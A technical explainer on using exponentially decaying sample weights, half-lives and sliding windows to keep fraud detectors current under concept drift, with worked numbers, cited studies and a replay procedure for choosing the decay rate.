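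Exponential decay also works on counts, such as those in a naive Bayes classifier. A naive Bayes fraud detector counts how often each feature value occurs among frauds and among genuine payments, and combines the resulting frequencies as if the features were independent within each class. In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) multiply every count by exp(−D) before adding a new example, so a larger D means faster forgetting. Suppose that a bank sees 400 frauds a day, that 20% of them have long been gift-card purchases, and that it multiplies its counts by 0.977 once a day, which gives a half-life of 30 days. The counts settle at about 17,510 frauds, 3,500 of them gift-card purchases. If the share then jumps to 40%, or 160 purchases a day, the gift-card count after one day is 0.977 × 3,500 + 160,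 or about 3,580, and the estimated share rises to 20.5%. If the new share lasts, the estimate reaches 30% after 30 days.

Recursive least squares extends the method to a linear model, which predicts y as θᵀx, a sum of the features x multiplied by coefficients θ. The aim is to minimise the decayed squared error, Σ λ^(t−i) · (yᵢ − θᵀxᵢ)². Landau and colleagues show that it is enough to store θ and a matrix P, which measures how uncertain the coefficients still are. For each new example the algorithm

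1. computes the error of the current model, e = y − θᵀx;
2. updates the matrix by P⁻¹ ← λP⁻¹ + xxᵀ;
3. corrects the coefficients by θ ← θ + P·x·e.

If the only feature is a constant 1, P⁻¹ is the total weight W, and the third step moves the average by e/W. Without forgetting (λ = 1), W keeps growing and each new example changes the model less than the one before. Landau and colleagues therefore consider λ = 1 unsuitable for systems that change over time. With forgetting, W settles at 1/(1 − λ), and the model keeps responding to new data at the same rate.

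Apart from the effect of the starting values, these updates give the same result as refitting the model on the whole weighted archive. They don't work for ensembles of decision trees, because no small set of sums contains everything needed to choose the best splits.

Keeping only running statistics can save a lot of storage. A bank with 200,000 payments a day and 100 features per payment would need 1.7 billion numbers to store 87 days of data. Recursive least squares needs 10,100 numbers, and naive Bayes with ten possible values per feature needs about 2,000 counts. But a bank that keeps only these statistics cannot test another half-life, add a feature or change to another type of model.

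### Comparison with sliding windows and equal weights

A sliding window trains on the most recent W periods with equal weight and on nothing older. The table compares it with the alternatives, for an archive of T periods:

| | Equal weights | Sliding window | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at age a | 1 | 1 if a is below W, otherwise 0 | λ^a |
| Effective sample size, in periods | T | W | (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) |
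| Average age, in periods | (T − 1)/2 | (W − 1)/2 | λ/(1 − λ) |
| Stored to update an average | One sum | The data in the window, or a subtotal per period | One sum |
| How old data lose influence | Only through dilution by new data | All at once | Gradually, never completely |

Schneider and colleagues list the need to store past observations as a drawback of a window. For sums and counts, an operator who moves the window one day at a time can reduce this storage by keeping one subtotal per day instead of every payment, and subtracting the oldest subtotal each day. An 87-day window then needs 87 times the storage of a decayed sum. Their other objection is that predictions can change abruptly when an influential old observation drops out of the window. If a large fraud campaign took place in one week, a detector with an 87-day window drops all the data from it within one week about three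 months later, whereas exponential weights spread the loss over months.

A window and a half-life are comparable when they have the same effective sample size. A 30-day half-life matches an 87-day window, and the formulas in the table show that the average age of the data is then also the same. The two differ only in how they spread the weight. The last 30 days hold 50% of the weight under exponential forgetting and 35% in the window. Data more than 87 days old hold about 13% under exponential forgetting and nothing in the window. After a sudden change, the exponentially weighted data therefore contain less of the old behaviour than the window does for about ten weeks, and more after that.

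Zaidi and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data streams of 5,000 examples whose distribution drifted at a controlled speed. They tried three versions of naive Bayes of increasing complexity, each with three window lengths and three decay rates. The table gives the error of the best classifier at each speed:

| Drift | Best error with a window | Best error with decay |
|---|---|---|
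| Fast | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| Medium | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Slow | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Decay clearly outperformed windows only when drift was fast. At the other speeds, the choice of method made little difference. The choice of settings may explain part of the advantage under fast drift. The windows held 20, 50 and 500 examples, while the decay rates correspond to effective sample sizes of about 13, 40 and 400. The fastest decay therefore forgot more quickly than the shortest window, which helps when drift is fast.

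*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) simulates a related task, in which an analyst chooses between versions of a model by their average error on past periods. As the history grew longer, equal weights led the analyst to choose the version that suited the distant past. Weights that shrank by a factor of 0.8 per period avoided this. Using only the latest period also avoided it, but the extra loss from choosing a poor version was three times as high. With only ten periods of history, using only the latest period did worse than equal weights, with an extra loss of 0.066 against 0.023.

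Equal weights have an advantage when the operator updates a model with a few training steps each period instead of refitting it fully. Ul Abrar, Michelusi and Larsson (2026), in *Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data*, study how closely such a model follows the best model for the weighted data. Under equal weights, each new period is a smaller share of the total, so the best model moves less and less, and the error caused by this movement shrinks towards zero. With exponential weights or a window, the best model keeps moving and the error generally doesn't disappear. But the best model for equally weighted data can be badly out of date, so following it closely doesn't guarantee good detection.

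### Traps in practice

An operator can measure age in examples or in calendar time. Zaidi and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues decay once per example, which is convenient in a stream. Suppose a bank sets the half-life to 6 million payments, which is 30 days at 200,000 payments a day. If the volume doubles in December, the half-life shrinks to 15 days, although fraud methods may not be changing any faster. A flood of automated payments would also shorten it. Calendar time is usually safer for a detector, because the half-life stays at 30 days whatever the volume. Busy days then count for more, in proportion to their payments. When updates come at irregular intervals, the operator multiplies the stored sums by 2^(−Δ/h), where Δ is the time since the last update and h is the half-life.

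Decay also changes the scale of the weights, which affects settings such as regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that many models add to the total loss to avoid fitting noise. Three years of equally weighted data have a total weight of 1,095 days' data. With a 30-day half-life the total drops to 44, so the same penalty becomes 25 times stronger relative to the data. A common remedy is to rescale the weights so that they average 1, but this makes the penalty as weak as it would be for 1,095 days of data, when the model has the equivalent of only 87. Multiplying each original weight by 1 + λ instead makes the total equal to the effective sample size, which is a better starting point, though the penalty still needs retuning after the half-life changes.

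Decision trees have a similar problem with the minimum size of a leaf, the group of examples that share a prediction. Some programs set the minimum as a number of examples and others as a total weight. Suppose the minimum is 20 examples and a leaf holds one payment from today and 19 from 300 days ago. The old payments have a combined weight of 0.02, so the leaf's prediction depends almost entirely on today's payment. A minimum total weight prevents this, but it has to be rescaled along with the weights. It also removes leaves for fraud schemes that haven't occurred for some time.

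Because fraud is rare, operators often give frauds a higher weight so that both classes count equally in training. Each example's final weight is its class weight times λ^a, and the operator should calculate the class weight from the decayed totals. Suppose an archive covers 60 days, with 200,000 payments a day, and frauds fell from 600 a day in the first month to 200 a day in the second. The undecayed totals give 499 genuine payments per fraud. With a 30-day half-life, the first month counts half as much as the second, and the ratio becomes 599. A class weight of 499 would then give frauds only 83% of the total weight of genuine payments. Class weights also raise all fraud scores by an amount that changes with the weights, so the operator has to reset the threshold after each retraining to keep the false positive rate constant.

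In recursive least squares, forgetting continues even when no useful data arrive. If a feature stays at zero, nothing is added to its part of P⁻¹, and that part is multiplied by λ in every period. Landau and colleagues point out that P grows without limit as a result. With a 30-day half-life, it doubles every 30 days and is about 4,600 times as large after a year. When the feature reappears, a single example can change its coefficient drastically. The usual precaution is to set an upper limit on P.

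In neural-network software, "weight decay" shrinks the model's own parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, whatever the age of the data, usually for regularisation. Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, tested whether it could also serve as a way of forgetting. In a mathematical model of learning from a stream, it did not improve a classifier that represents each class by a typical example. In small neural networks, its effect depended strongly on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. An operator who wants old data to count less should therefore change the sample weights, not this setting.

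### FraudFox

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to help decide which orders to let through and which to send to investigators. Several separate modules, called oracles, each give an order a risk score. The system multiplies each score by a blending weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of fraud. When the true label of an order becomes known, the system adjusts the blending weights with an extended Kalman filter, a relative of recursive least squares that also works for probabilities. Like recursive least squares, the filter stores its current estimates and a matrix that measures how uncertain they are.

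In FraudFox, the influence of past orders on the blending weights fades. FraudFox has no archive of decaying examples, and the forgetting does not affect the oracles. Each labelled order gets a factor a, which depends on the time since the customer placed it, and the filter multiplies its usual correction by a. If a is 1, the filter works as normal and forgets nothing. Any other value leaves the filter more uncertain after the update than it would normally be, so later orders have more influence. A value above 2 leaves it more uncertain than it was before the update. If a stayed above 2, the uncertainty would grow with every informative order, so such values are only suitable for occasional use. Butler and colleagues call this exponential forgetting, but they don't specify how a depends on time, so FraudFox has no half-life that another operator could copy.

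In this design, the extra uncertainty is proportional to how much information an order provides about the blending weights. It therefore doesn't build up when no informative orders arrive, as it can in recursive least squares.

FraudFox has a second exponential formula, which is easy to confuse with forgetting. It gives an order the weight β·e^(−αD), where D is the order's distance from the boundary between passing and investigating. Fraudsters test the system and tend to settle just below this boundary, so orders near it get more weight, however old they are.

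A chart of fraud losses at Amazon shows a drop after FraudFox was introduced, but Butler and colleagues give no figures, and the drop reflects the whole system, not just forgetting. They tested forgetting separately on artificial data with two oracles, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped roles at step 30. The loss jumped for every method. It stayed high when the blending weights were fixed and fell when the filter updated them, faster with forgetting than without. Forgetting should help most after a sudden, complete change like this one, and the test did not include an oracle that becomes useful again after a long absence.

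## The trade-off between lag and noise

A longer half-life gives a detector more data, but the data are older. Raising the half-life from 30 to 90 days triples both the effective sample size and the average age of the data. The larger sample reduces estimation noise, the error from having too few examples, but the older data increase lag, the error from describing an earlier state of the world. The best half-life minimizes the sum of the two errors, and in simple cases a short calculation gives its value.

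### Tracking an average that moves

Suppose that an operator wants to know the current average of some quantity, such as the amount of a fraudulent payment. In each period t the operator sees one observation, yₜ = μₜ + eₜ, where μₜ is the true average at that time and eₜ is random noise with variance s². The estimate is the exponentially weighted average of everything seen so far:

mₜ = (1 − λ) · (yₜ + λ·yₜ₋₁ + λ²·yₜ₋₂ + …)

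The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1.

If the errors are independent, the variance of the estimate is s² divided by the effective sample size:

noise = s² · (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

It shrinks towards zero as λ approaches 1.

The lag depends on how the average moves. Suppose that it rises by a fixed amount d in every period. An observation of age a is then too low by d·a on average. The weighted average age of the data is λ/(1 − λ), so the estimate is too low by dλ/(1 − λ). The expected squared error is the noise plus the square of this lag:

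error = s² · (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) + d² · λ²/(1 − λ)²

When the decay rate r = 1 − λ is small, the error is close to s²r/2 + d²/r². Faster forgetting raises the noise in proportion to r and lowers the squared lag in proportion to 1/r². The slope of the sum, s²/2 − 2d²/r³, is zero at

1 − λ ≈ (4d²/s²)^(1/3)

Take s = 1 and d = 0.01, so that the average needs 100 periods to move by as much as the typical error of a single observation. The formula gives a decay rate of 0.074, or a half-life of about 9 periods. The exact errors are:

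| Half-life, in periods | Noise | Squared lag | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.001 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.074 |
| 9 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| 15 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 0.183 | 0.195 |
| 90 | 0.004 | 1.673 | 1.677 |

A half-life of 2 periods triples the error, and one of 90 periods multiplies it by about 31. Using only the latest observation would give an error of 1, so here a memory of 90 periods is worse than no memory. The error from too short a memory can never exceed s², whereas the error from too long a memory under steady drift has no upper limit.

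Small mistakes matter much less, since halving or doubling the best half-life raises the error by about half. Because the formula takes a cube root, an operator who misjudges d by a factor of nearly three still gets within a factor of two of the best half-life.

Many quantities wander without a fixed direction. In a random walk, the average takes a step of random size and sign in each period, with mean zero and variance q. The estimate misses part of each past step, namely the share of the weight that lies on data from before that step. This share is λ for the latest step, λ² for the one before it, and so on, so the expected squared lag is

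q · (λ² + λ⁴ + …) = q · λ²/(1 − λ²)

For slow forgetting this is about q/(2r). Adding the noise s²r/2 and minimising the sum gives

1 − λ ≈ √q / s

For a random walk with s = 1 and steps of typical size 0.01, the best decay rate is 0.01, which gives a half-life of 69 periods and an error of about 0.01. The steps are as large as under steady drift, but most of them cancel. After 100 periods the random walk has typically moved by 0.1 and the steady drift by 1, so old data stay useful for much longer than under steady drift.

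For a random walk, no weighted average of the observations has a smaller long-run expected error than exponential forgetting. Under steady drift, other weights can do better. Brown's double exponential smoothing, a forecasting method, gives negative weights to the oldest observations to extrapolate the trend. This removes the lag entirely, but the noise is about two and a half times as large as with exponential forgetting at the same forgetting factor. The method is hard to use for training a detector because negative weights reward the model for being wrong about old examples.

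Both formulas assume that the errors are independent. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) simulates an average that rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 2,048 periods, with noise that keeps the same value for at least five periods at a time. The error is smallest at an intermediate half-life, as the calculation predicts. If the noise were independent, the cube-root formula would give a best half-life of about 55 periods for these settings. Because the noise comes in bursts, the variance of a long average is about seven times as large, which lengthens the best half-life to about 105 periods. Card frauds also come in bursts, so a bank that treats each fraud as independent evidence will choose too short a memory.

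For sudden drift, suppose that the average jumped by Δ g periods ago and has been stable since. A sliding window of W periods, with W larger than g, takes a share 1 − g/W of its data from before the jump, so its squared lag is Δ²(1 − g/W)². When W is just above g, this lag is tiny because the share is small and then squared, while the extra data noticeably reduce the noise. The best window therefore extends slightly past the jump. In another simulation by Brock and Nagler, the average jumped by 0.1 256 periods before the end, and the best window by this formula is about 300 periods. The best window grows as more time passes after the jump, so no fixed memory length is best throughout.

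### From an average to a detector

A naive Bayes detector consists of many such averages, one for each feature value in each class. Suppose that 20% of 400 daily frauds are gift-card purchases. One day's share has a variance of 0.2 · 0.8/400 = 0.0004. If the share rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the best half-life is about three days. If the bank tracks the share within a single scheme that supplies only a dozen frauds a day, and the share drifts equally fast, the variance is 33 times as large and the best half-life is about ten days. By the same rule, the best half-life is half as long for a bank with eight times as many payments.

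Logistic regression and neural networks have coefficients that depend on each other, so an operator can't treat them as separate averages. The same two kinds of error remain. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, analyse a linear model with p coefficients, trained with exponential weights to minimise the squared error. They split its excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of the best possible model, into an estimation part and a part that they call oracle drift. Oracle drift is the extra loss of the model that fits the weighted past best, compared with the model that fits the present best. If the best coefficients and the distribution of the inputs move by an amount of order κ per period, the excess loss is at most of the order of

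p/H + κ²H², where H = 1/(1 − λ)

H is the total weight in periods, so it measures the length of the memory. The lag enters as a square because the loss is flat around its minimum, so a small displacement from the best coefficients raises the loss very little. The best memory length is proportional to (p/κ²)^(1/3), which is the cube-root rule again. If the distance between past and present grows only with the square root of the time between them, as it typically does in a random walk, the same calculation gives (p/κ²)^(1/2), the square-root rule.

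These bounds show how the best memory length changes with the problem. For example, a model with eight times as many coefficients should have a memory about twice as long if the speed of drift stays the same. But the bounds leave out constants and logarithms, so an operator can't use them to calculate a half-life in days.

This analysis goes back to the learning theory of the early 1990s. Bartlett studied learning from a slowly changing distribution in 1992, and Helmbold and Long studied a classification rule that changes a little between examples. A rough version of the argument assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the correct label changes for a share Δ of all items with each new example. A classifier trained on the last N examples has an error rate of about D/N from having limited data, where D measures the complexity of the possible rules, plus up to about NΔ from using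 old data. The sum is smallest at N = √(D/Δ), where it equals 2√(DΔ), so halving it requires drift that is four times slower. Helmbold and Long proved that, for some kinds of rule, no algorithm can do better than a limit of this form.

The lag in this argument grows in proportion to the age of the data instead of its square. Much of the later theory has the same property because it measures drift by discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss across all models that training could choose. Brock and Nagler show that this measure can greatly overstate the harm done by slow drift. For a linear model, the discrepancy bound suggests a memory of the order of (p/κ)^(1/2). With one coefficient and κ = 0.001, that is about 32 periods instead of 100, ignoring constants. An operator who followed the bound would discard data that were still useful.

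### Why fast forgetting favours simple models

The noise depends on the number of coefficients in the model, which the designer may be able to choose. Zaidi and colleagues hypothesize that the best forgetting rate rises with the speed of drift, as the formulas above predict. They also hypothesize that as forgetting gets faster, the best model will have lower variance, even if its bias is higher. Bias is the error that a model would make even with unlimited data because it is too simple, and variance is the amount by which its predictions change from one training sample to another.

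They tested this in the same experiment that compared decay with windows. Of its three versions of naive Bayes, the plain one counts single feature values, A1DE also counts pairs of features, and A2DE counts triples, which lets A1DE and A2DE represent relations between features. The artificial data had 200 yes/no features, of which 100 were pure noise. The class and two of the features never drifted. After every ten examples, the researchers picked half of the features and moved their probabilities by 5 percentage points for fast drift, 1 point for medium drift and 0.05 points for slow drift. Each classifier predicted every example before learning from it. These are the average errors at the best decay rate for each classifier:

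| Drift | Naive Bayes | A1DE (pairs) | A2DE (triples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 18.6% | 28.3% | 40.8% |
| Medium | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Slow | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The simplest model performed best under fast drift, and the model of middle complexity performed best under medium drift. Under slow drift the two more complex models were almost equal, with A2DE ahead by 0.05 points. For naive Bayes, the fastest of the three decay rates, with a half-life of under five examples, was best under fast drift, and the middle rate was best under medium drift.

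The fastest decay leaves about 13 effective examples. One yes/no feature and the class have four combinations, so naive Bayes has about three examples for each. Three yes/no features and the class have 16, so A2DE has fewer than one for each. A2DE could describe the data more accurately than naive Bayes, but under fast drift it never has enough current data to do so.

Contrary to the first hypothesis, A1DE and A2DE did best with slow forgetting when drift was fast. Zaidi and colleagues explain that these models failed to learn the drifting features at any decay rate. They could still learn the class and the two features that never changed, and a long memory is best for those.

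They also ran the three classifiers on four real data streams. With the best settings, their classifiers had lower error than the best of twelve established methods on three of the four, for example 10.6% against 13.0% on the electricity data and 32.7% against 33.4% on the airline data. This comparison favours their classifiers, because they picked the best window or decay rate after seeing the results and did not tune the twelve competitors. It shows that a good combination of model and forgetting rate exists for each stream, but an operator would still have to find it in advance.

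A bank with 400 frauds a day that shortens its half-life from 90 days to 7 cuts its effective number of frauds from about 104,000 to 8,000. It should also consider smaller trees or stronger regularisation, since a model that suited the larger sample will probably overfit the smaller one. Brock and Nagler give a rule for a simple model that divides the range of one feature into equal bins and predicts the average in each. For a fixed memory length H, the best number of bins is proportional to H^(1/3), so a memory eight times as long supports twice as many bins. In their simulation the lag also rose with the number of bins, because finer bins pick up more of the drift, which is a further reason to keep a model coarse when drift is fast.

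### Random shifts and the choice of weights

The calculations so far assume a form of drift and find the best half-life for it. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, ask which weights are best, exponential or not. Their method, RIDER, covers the changes that remain after an operator has accounted for trends, seasons and other predictable causes. It treats these remaining changes as the sum of many small random shifts.

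Their model starts with a fixed long-run distribution of items, each a set of features with a label, and divides it into many small cells of equal probability. In each period it multiplies the probability of every cell by a random positive factor with an average of 1. For example, slightly more small night-time purchases occur one week and slightly fewer the next, and the share of fraud among them also shifts. The factors are independent across cells, but a cell's factor can be similar from one period to the next.

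Suppose that training gives the weight βₖ to the data from k periods ago, with weights that add up to 1. For large samples, Jeong and colleagues prove that the expected excess loss in the next period is proportional to

[ E(W₀ − Σ βₖWₖ)² + Σ βₖ²rₖ ] · μ

W₀ is the random factor of a cell in the next period, and Wₖ is its factor k periods earlier. The first term, the distributional variation, corresponds to lag and measures how badly the weighted past matches the next period. The second term, the sampling variation, corresponds to noise. The ratio rₖ is the number of cells divided by the number of examples k periods earlier, so it is large when data are scarce. If every period has the same number of examples, rₖ is a constant r, and the second term equals r divided by the effective sample size in periods. The multiplier μ measures how hard the problem is for the model. For a well-specified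 model with logarithmic loss, μ equals the number of parameters.

Because μ multiplies both terms, the best weights don't depend on the model. This conflicts with the rule that a linear model with more coefficients should remember longer, because the two analyses assume different kinds of drift. Random shifts in every cell disturb all the coefficients, so adding coefficients increases noise and lag in the same proportion. Under a steady drift of fixed size, adding coefficients increases the noise but not the lag. Small changes in the habits of thousands of customers resemble the random shifts, and a single growing fraud scheme is closer to steady drift. With either kind of drift, a complex model loses more than a simple one when its memory is short.

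Three common practices turn out to be optimal or nearly so under different conditions:

- When data are so scarce that sampling variation dominates, the best method is to pool everything, with equal weight for each example.
- When each period has plenty of data and each cell's factor moves back towards its average, keeping a share φ of its deviation from one period to the next, the best method gives the weight φ to the latest period and spreads the remaining 1 − φ evenly over all periods.
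- When each period has plenty of data and the factors combine such lasting deviations with disturbances that last only one period, the best weights decay exponentially, again with a remainder spread evenly over all periods.

Jeong and colleagues describe the middle case as using the most recent data, because the weight on any single old period vanishes as the archive grows. However, the combined weight on the old periods doesn't vanish, and is 30% when φ = 0.7. Using the latest period alone is optimal only when φ is close to 1, meaning that deviations hardly fade.

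In the exponential case, the weights shrink by a factor θ per period, and the decaying part makes up (φ − θ)/(1 − θ) of the total. With φ = 0.95 and θ = 0.8, three quarters of the weight decays with a half-life of about three periods, and one quarter stays spread over the whole archive. As φ approaches 1, the evenly spread part disappears and the weights become purely exponential, as for the random walk. One-period disturbances have the same effect here as noise did in the earlier calculation, so even a bank with unlimited data per day would have a reason to average over several days, because any single day may be unusual.

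The remaining weight is spread evenly because the model assumes that the world keeps returning to the same long-run distribution, so even very old data describe something that remains true on average. Purely exponential weights imply that there is no such distribution. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that independent factors are a strong assumption and that real drift may combine random and systematic changes.

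They tested the method on three tasks, estimating the weights from past data each time. One task was to predict a person's gender from American yearbook photographs, with training pictures from before 1970 and test pictures from later. They took neural networks that other researchers had trained with eleven different methods and retrained the last part of each with RIDER's weights. Accuracy rose for ten of the eleven. For ordinary training it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%, and the largest gain was from 77.5% to 83.1%. These gains are measured against the original networks, so some of the improvement may come from the retraining and not from the weights.

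The other two tasks tested the weights more directly. For 15 stock indices, the researchers predicted the next day's volatility with a linear model that they refitted every week from 2006 to 2012. RIDER clearly beat both equal weights and a ten-week window, but it did no better than exponential weights with a tuned half-life (p = 0.57). Its estimated weights also looked exponential on average. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why exponential weights work in practice. The resemblance is partly due to their constraints, which kept the weights from rising with age and capped them by reference to exponential weights.

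In the remaining test, they predicted the length of New York taxi rides in late December 2022 from the Decembers of 2019, 2020 and 2021. RIDER used the Novembers of all four years to estimate which years were alike. It gave the pandemic year 2020 no weight in most runs, and gave 2019 slightly more weight than 2021. Its predictions were better than those from equal weights or from the latest year alone. Exponential weighting could not produce these weights, because it always gives 2020 more weight than 2019.

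### When old data do harm

All these formulas assume that the best model moves. If it doesn't, the lag is zero at any half-life and forgetting only adds noise. A detector's data can change a lot without changing the best model.

Brock and Nagler work through two such cases for a linear model that can represent the true relation. In one, the outcomes become more erratic while their average for given inputs stays the same. In the other, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. The best coefficients are constant in both cases, so training on the whole history with equal weights is sound. With n past observations, the excess loss is of order p/n, as it is without drift.

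If customers' spending becomes more erratic, every model's errors increase, even a perfect one's. An operator who watches only the loss may conclude that the model is out of date and shorten its memory. That makes the predictions worse, because noisier data need a longer half-life. Discrepancy can mislead in the same way, since it also rises with noise. In a simulation by Brock and Nagler, the discrepancy grew as the noise variance rose from 0.12 to 2.7, although the best prediction never changed.

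Under real drift, old data are misleading. A fraud detector's archive may hold thousands of two-euro payments labelled genuine from before thieves began using such payments to test stolen cards. No model, however flexible, can fit both these examples and the new ones, so the trade-off between lag and noise applies in full.

Under virtual drift, the old and new examples don't contradict each other, so old data mislead only a model that is too simple to fit both. Suppose that 5% of electronics purchases and 0.1% of clothing purchases from foreign web shops are fraudulent, and that these rates never change. Last year 90% of the foreign purchases were clothing and the rest electronics, and this year the proportions are reversed. A detector whose only input is whether the shop is foreign should have given these purchases a fraud probability of 0.6% last year and should give them 4.5% now. If it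 is trained with equal weight on both years, and each year has the same number of foreign purchases, its estimate is about 2.6%. A detector that also uses the type of goods learns the 5% and 0.1% rates from either year, and last year's data make its estimate for clothing more precise.

The example also shows that whether drift is real or virtual depends on the features. If the features include the type of goods, only the inputs have drifted, but if they omit it, the probability of fraud for the same recorded input has changed, which is real drift. Adding a feature can therefore help more than shortening the half-life, because it removes the conflict between old and new data and lets the operator keep both.

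Even when old data don't contradict the new, they can distort the class shares. In the example of night-time gift-card purchases, a doubling of fraud raised the correct probability of fraud from 29% to 44%. The operator can adjust for this without discarding any data by multiplying the old odds of fraud by the factor by which the overall odds have changed. Doubling the old odds of 40 to 100 gives 80 to 100, or 44%.

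Experiments that tried to make a model forget by shrinking its parameters, without sample weights, gave similar results. In *Prototype-based classifiers in the presence of concept drift*, Biehl, Abadi and colleagues (2019) made the share of one class rise slowly from 50% to 80%, switch suddenly between 25% and 75%, or oscillate regularly. Shrinking did not make the classifier adapt faster, and slightly raised its error on the current mix of classes. In an earlier study by the same group, where the classes themselves moved, shrinking helped. Straat and colleagues trained small neural networks to follow a changing rule. A little shrinking lowered the final error, but too much left the networks with a crude approximation of the rule. Biehl and colleagues point out that shrinking also limits how far a classifier can shift its decision boundary, so this side effect, rather than forgetting, may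 explain part of the poor result with changing class shares.

Old data also take up a model's capacity. If the operator limits a decision tree to 20 leaves, every leaf that describes an abandoned fraud scheme leaves one fewer for current schemes. Giving old examples less weight makes the tree use its leaves for current payments. A larger tree is an alternative if there are enough examples to fill the extra leaves.

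Accumulating data is enough when labels keep their meaning and the model has spare capacity, as with the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week on all past prompts, weighted equally. A fraud detector usually faces both kinds of drift. The meaning of two-euro payments changes while hundreds of other patterns keep theirs, and a single half-life discards evidence about all of them at the same rate. Zaidi and colleagues therefore suggest developing models that forget at different rates for different groups of features, which would let a detector follow the patterns that change without losing what it has learned about the rest.

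## Choosing a decay rate from past data

Calculating the best half-life requires knowing how fast fraud is changing, which is hard to measure and differs from month to month. Operators usually test half-lives on past data instead. The operator picks an earlier date, trains the detector on what the bank knew at that time, and counts the frauds it misses in the following weeks. Repeating this for several dates and several half-lives shows which half-life would have worked best.

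### The procedure

Suppose that a bank retrains its detector every month and has most labels after 30 days. In a replay, the operator

1. chooses a grid of half-lives, such as 7, 30, 90 and 365 days, and adds infinity, which means equal weights;
2. picks several past training dates, spread over at least a year to cover busy and quiet seasons;
3. takes, for each date, only the payments made at least 30 days earlier, because the bank would not yet have had labels for newer ones;
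4. trains one model for each half-life on these payments;
5. sets each model's threshold to the false positive rate of the deployed detector, for example 0.1%;
6. tests each model on the month after the training date and records its false negative rate;
7. compares the half-lives by their average over the test months, their worst month and their spread.

Five half-lives and four dates require 20 training runs. A finer grid adds little, because performance changes slowly around the best half-life.

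Without the gap in step 3, every model would learn from a month of labels that a deployed model would not yet have. Fraud schemes that last only a few weeks would then make short half-lives look better than they are. The one-week gap in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* is a simplification, since customers report some frauds within days while others stay hidden for months. A bank that stores the arrival date of every label can instead reconstruct exactly which labels it had on each date. Features that depend on labels, such as a shop's recent fraud rate, also need to be computed from only the labels available at the time.

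Step 5 is complicated by the fact that, in deployment, the threshold comes from past payments and its false positive rate drifts, as with the malware detector whose 0.1% threshold flagged 0.62% of harmless files in one month. Two half-lives can therefore have different false positive rates in the same test month, so their false negative rates aren't comparable. For this reason, *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), which tests ways of spotting faulty data from a particle-physics experiment, reports two results. One uses a threshold from past clean data and includes the resulting false positive rate. The other sets the threshold on the clean test data, so that every detector has a false positive rate of exactly 1%. A bank can rank half-lives by the second kind of result and use the first to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

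The regularisation penalty also needs retuning for each half-life, or the replay will partly compare penalties rather than half-lives. Tallis and Yadav (2018), in *Reacting to Variations in Product Demand*, use the quicker rule of multiplying the penalty by the average weight of the training examples. This is equivalent to rescaling the weights to average 1, so it leaves the penalty too weak.

A random split of the archive can't replace the time-ordered test, because it doesn't penalise equal weights for being out of date.

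Random splits can still be useful for other decisions, such as when to stop training. Researchers commonly make that decision by holding back the newest part of the past data. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) trained neural networks on tables of industrial data and tested them on later data. Holding back a random part instead gave better but less stable results. One reason is that a random split leaves recent examples in the training set. Performance improved when they kept the validation and test sets the same and only moved the training data closer to the test period. Once an operator has chosen a half-life, the final model should therefore train on all labelled data, including the months used for testing.

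### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They show the share of frauds that a small bank would have missed at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each test month has 400 frauds, and the archive goes back three years. A new fraud scheme appeared in the middle of March and died out by July.

| Half-life | February | May | August | November | Average | Worst month | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
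| 7 days | 36% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 35% | 36% | 3 points |
| 30 days | 28% | 34% | 27% | 31% | 30% | 34% | 7 points |
| 90 days | 24% | 38% | 23% | 27% | 28% | 38% | 15 points |
| 365 days | 23% | 46% | 22% | 25% | 29% | 46% | 24 points |
| Infinite | 24% | 52% | 24% | 24% | 31% | 52% | 28 points |

Over the four months, the bank would have missed 448 frauds with a 90-day half-life and 480 with a 30-day one. In May, the worst month, it would have missed 152 with 90 days and 136 with 30. A bank should prefer 90 days if it can absorb a bad month, but may prefer 30 if it would lose a large client after one.

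The smallest spread alone is a poor basis for choosing a half-life. The 7-day half-life has a spread of only three points because it misses about a third of the frauds every month.

The half-life with the lowest average miss rate depends on how often months like May occur. With a 90-day half-life, the miss rate is four points lower than with a 30-day one in the other three months and four points higher in May, so 90 days is better on average unless more than half of all months are like May. With a 365-day half-life, the miss rate is 1.3 points lower than with a 90-day one in ordinary months and eight points higher in May, so 365 days is better on average if fewer than one month in seven is like May. In the test, one month in four was like May, which may be an unusually high proportion. If the bank had tested only February, August and November, it would have chosen 365 days.

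### A half-life of five days

Tallis and Yadav ran such a replay at the advertising company Criteo. Their logistic regression predicts whether a click on a shopping advertisement will lead to a sale. For each test day, they trained a model on the preceding weeks. They tried half-lives from 3 to 30 days on five weeks of data, and a half-life of five days gave the best average result.

They then sorted five advertisers' weeks by how far the share of clicks that led to a sale had moved from its level in the previous 30 days. Their score measures how much better a model predicts than a constant probability does. In weeks with extreme movements, the five-day half-life raised the score for all five advertisers, by 20% to 362%. In the calmest weeks, it raised the score by 6% to 7% for two advertisers and lowered it by 7% to 10% for the other three. Extreme and calm weeks were about equally common.

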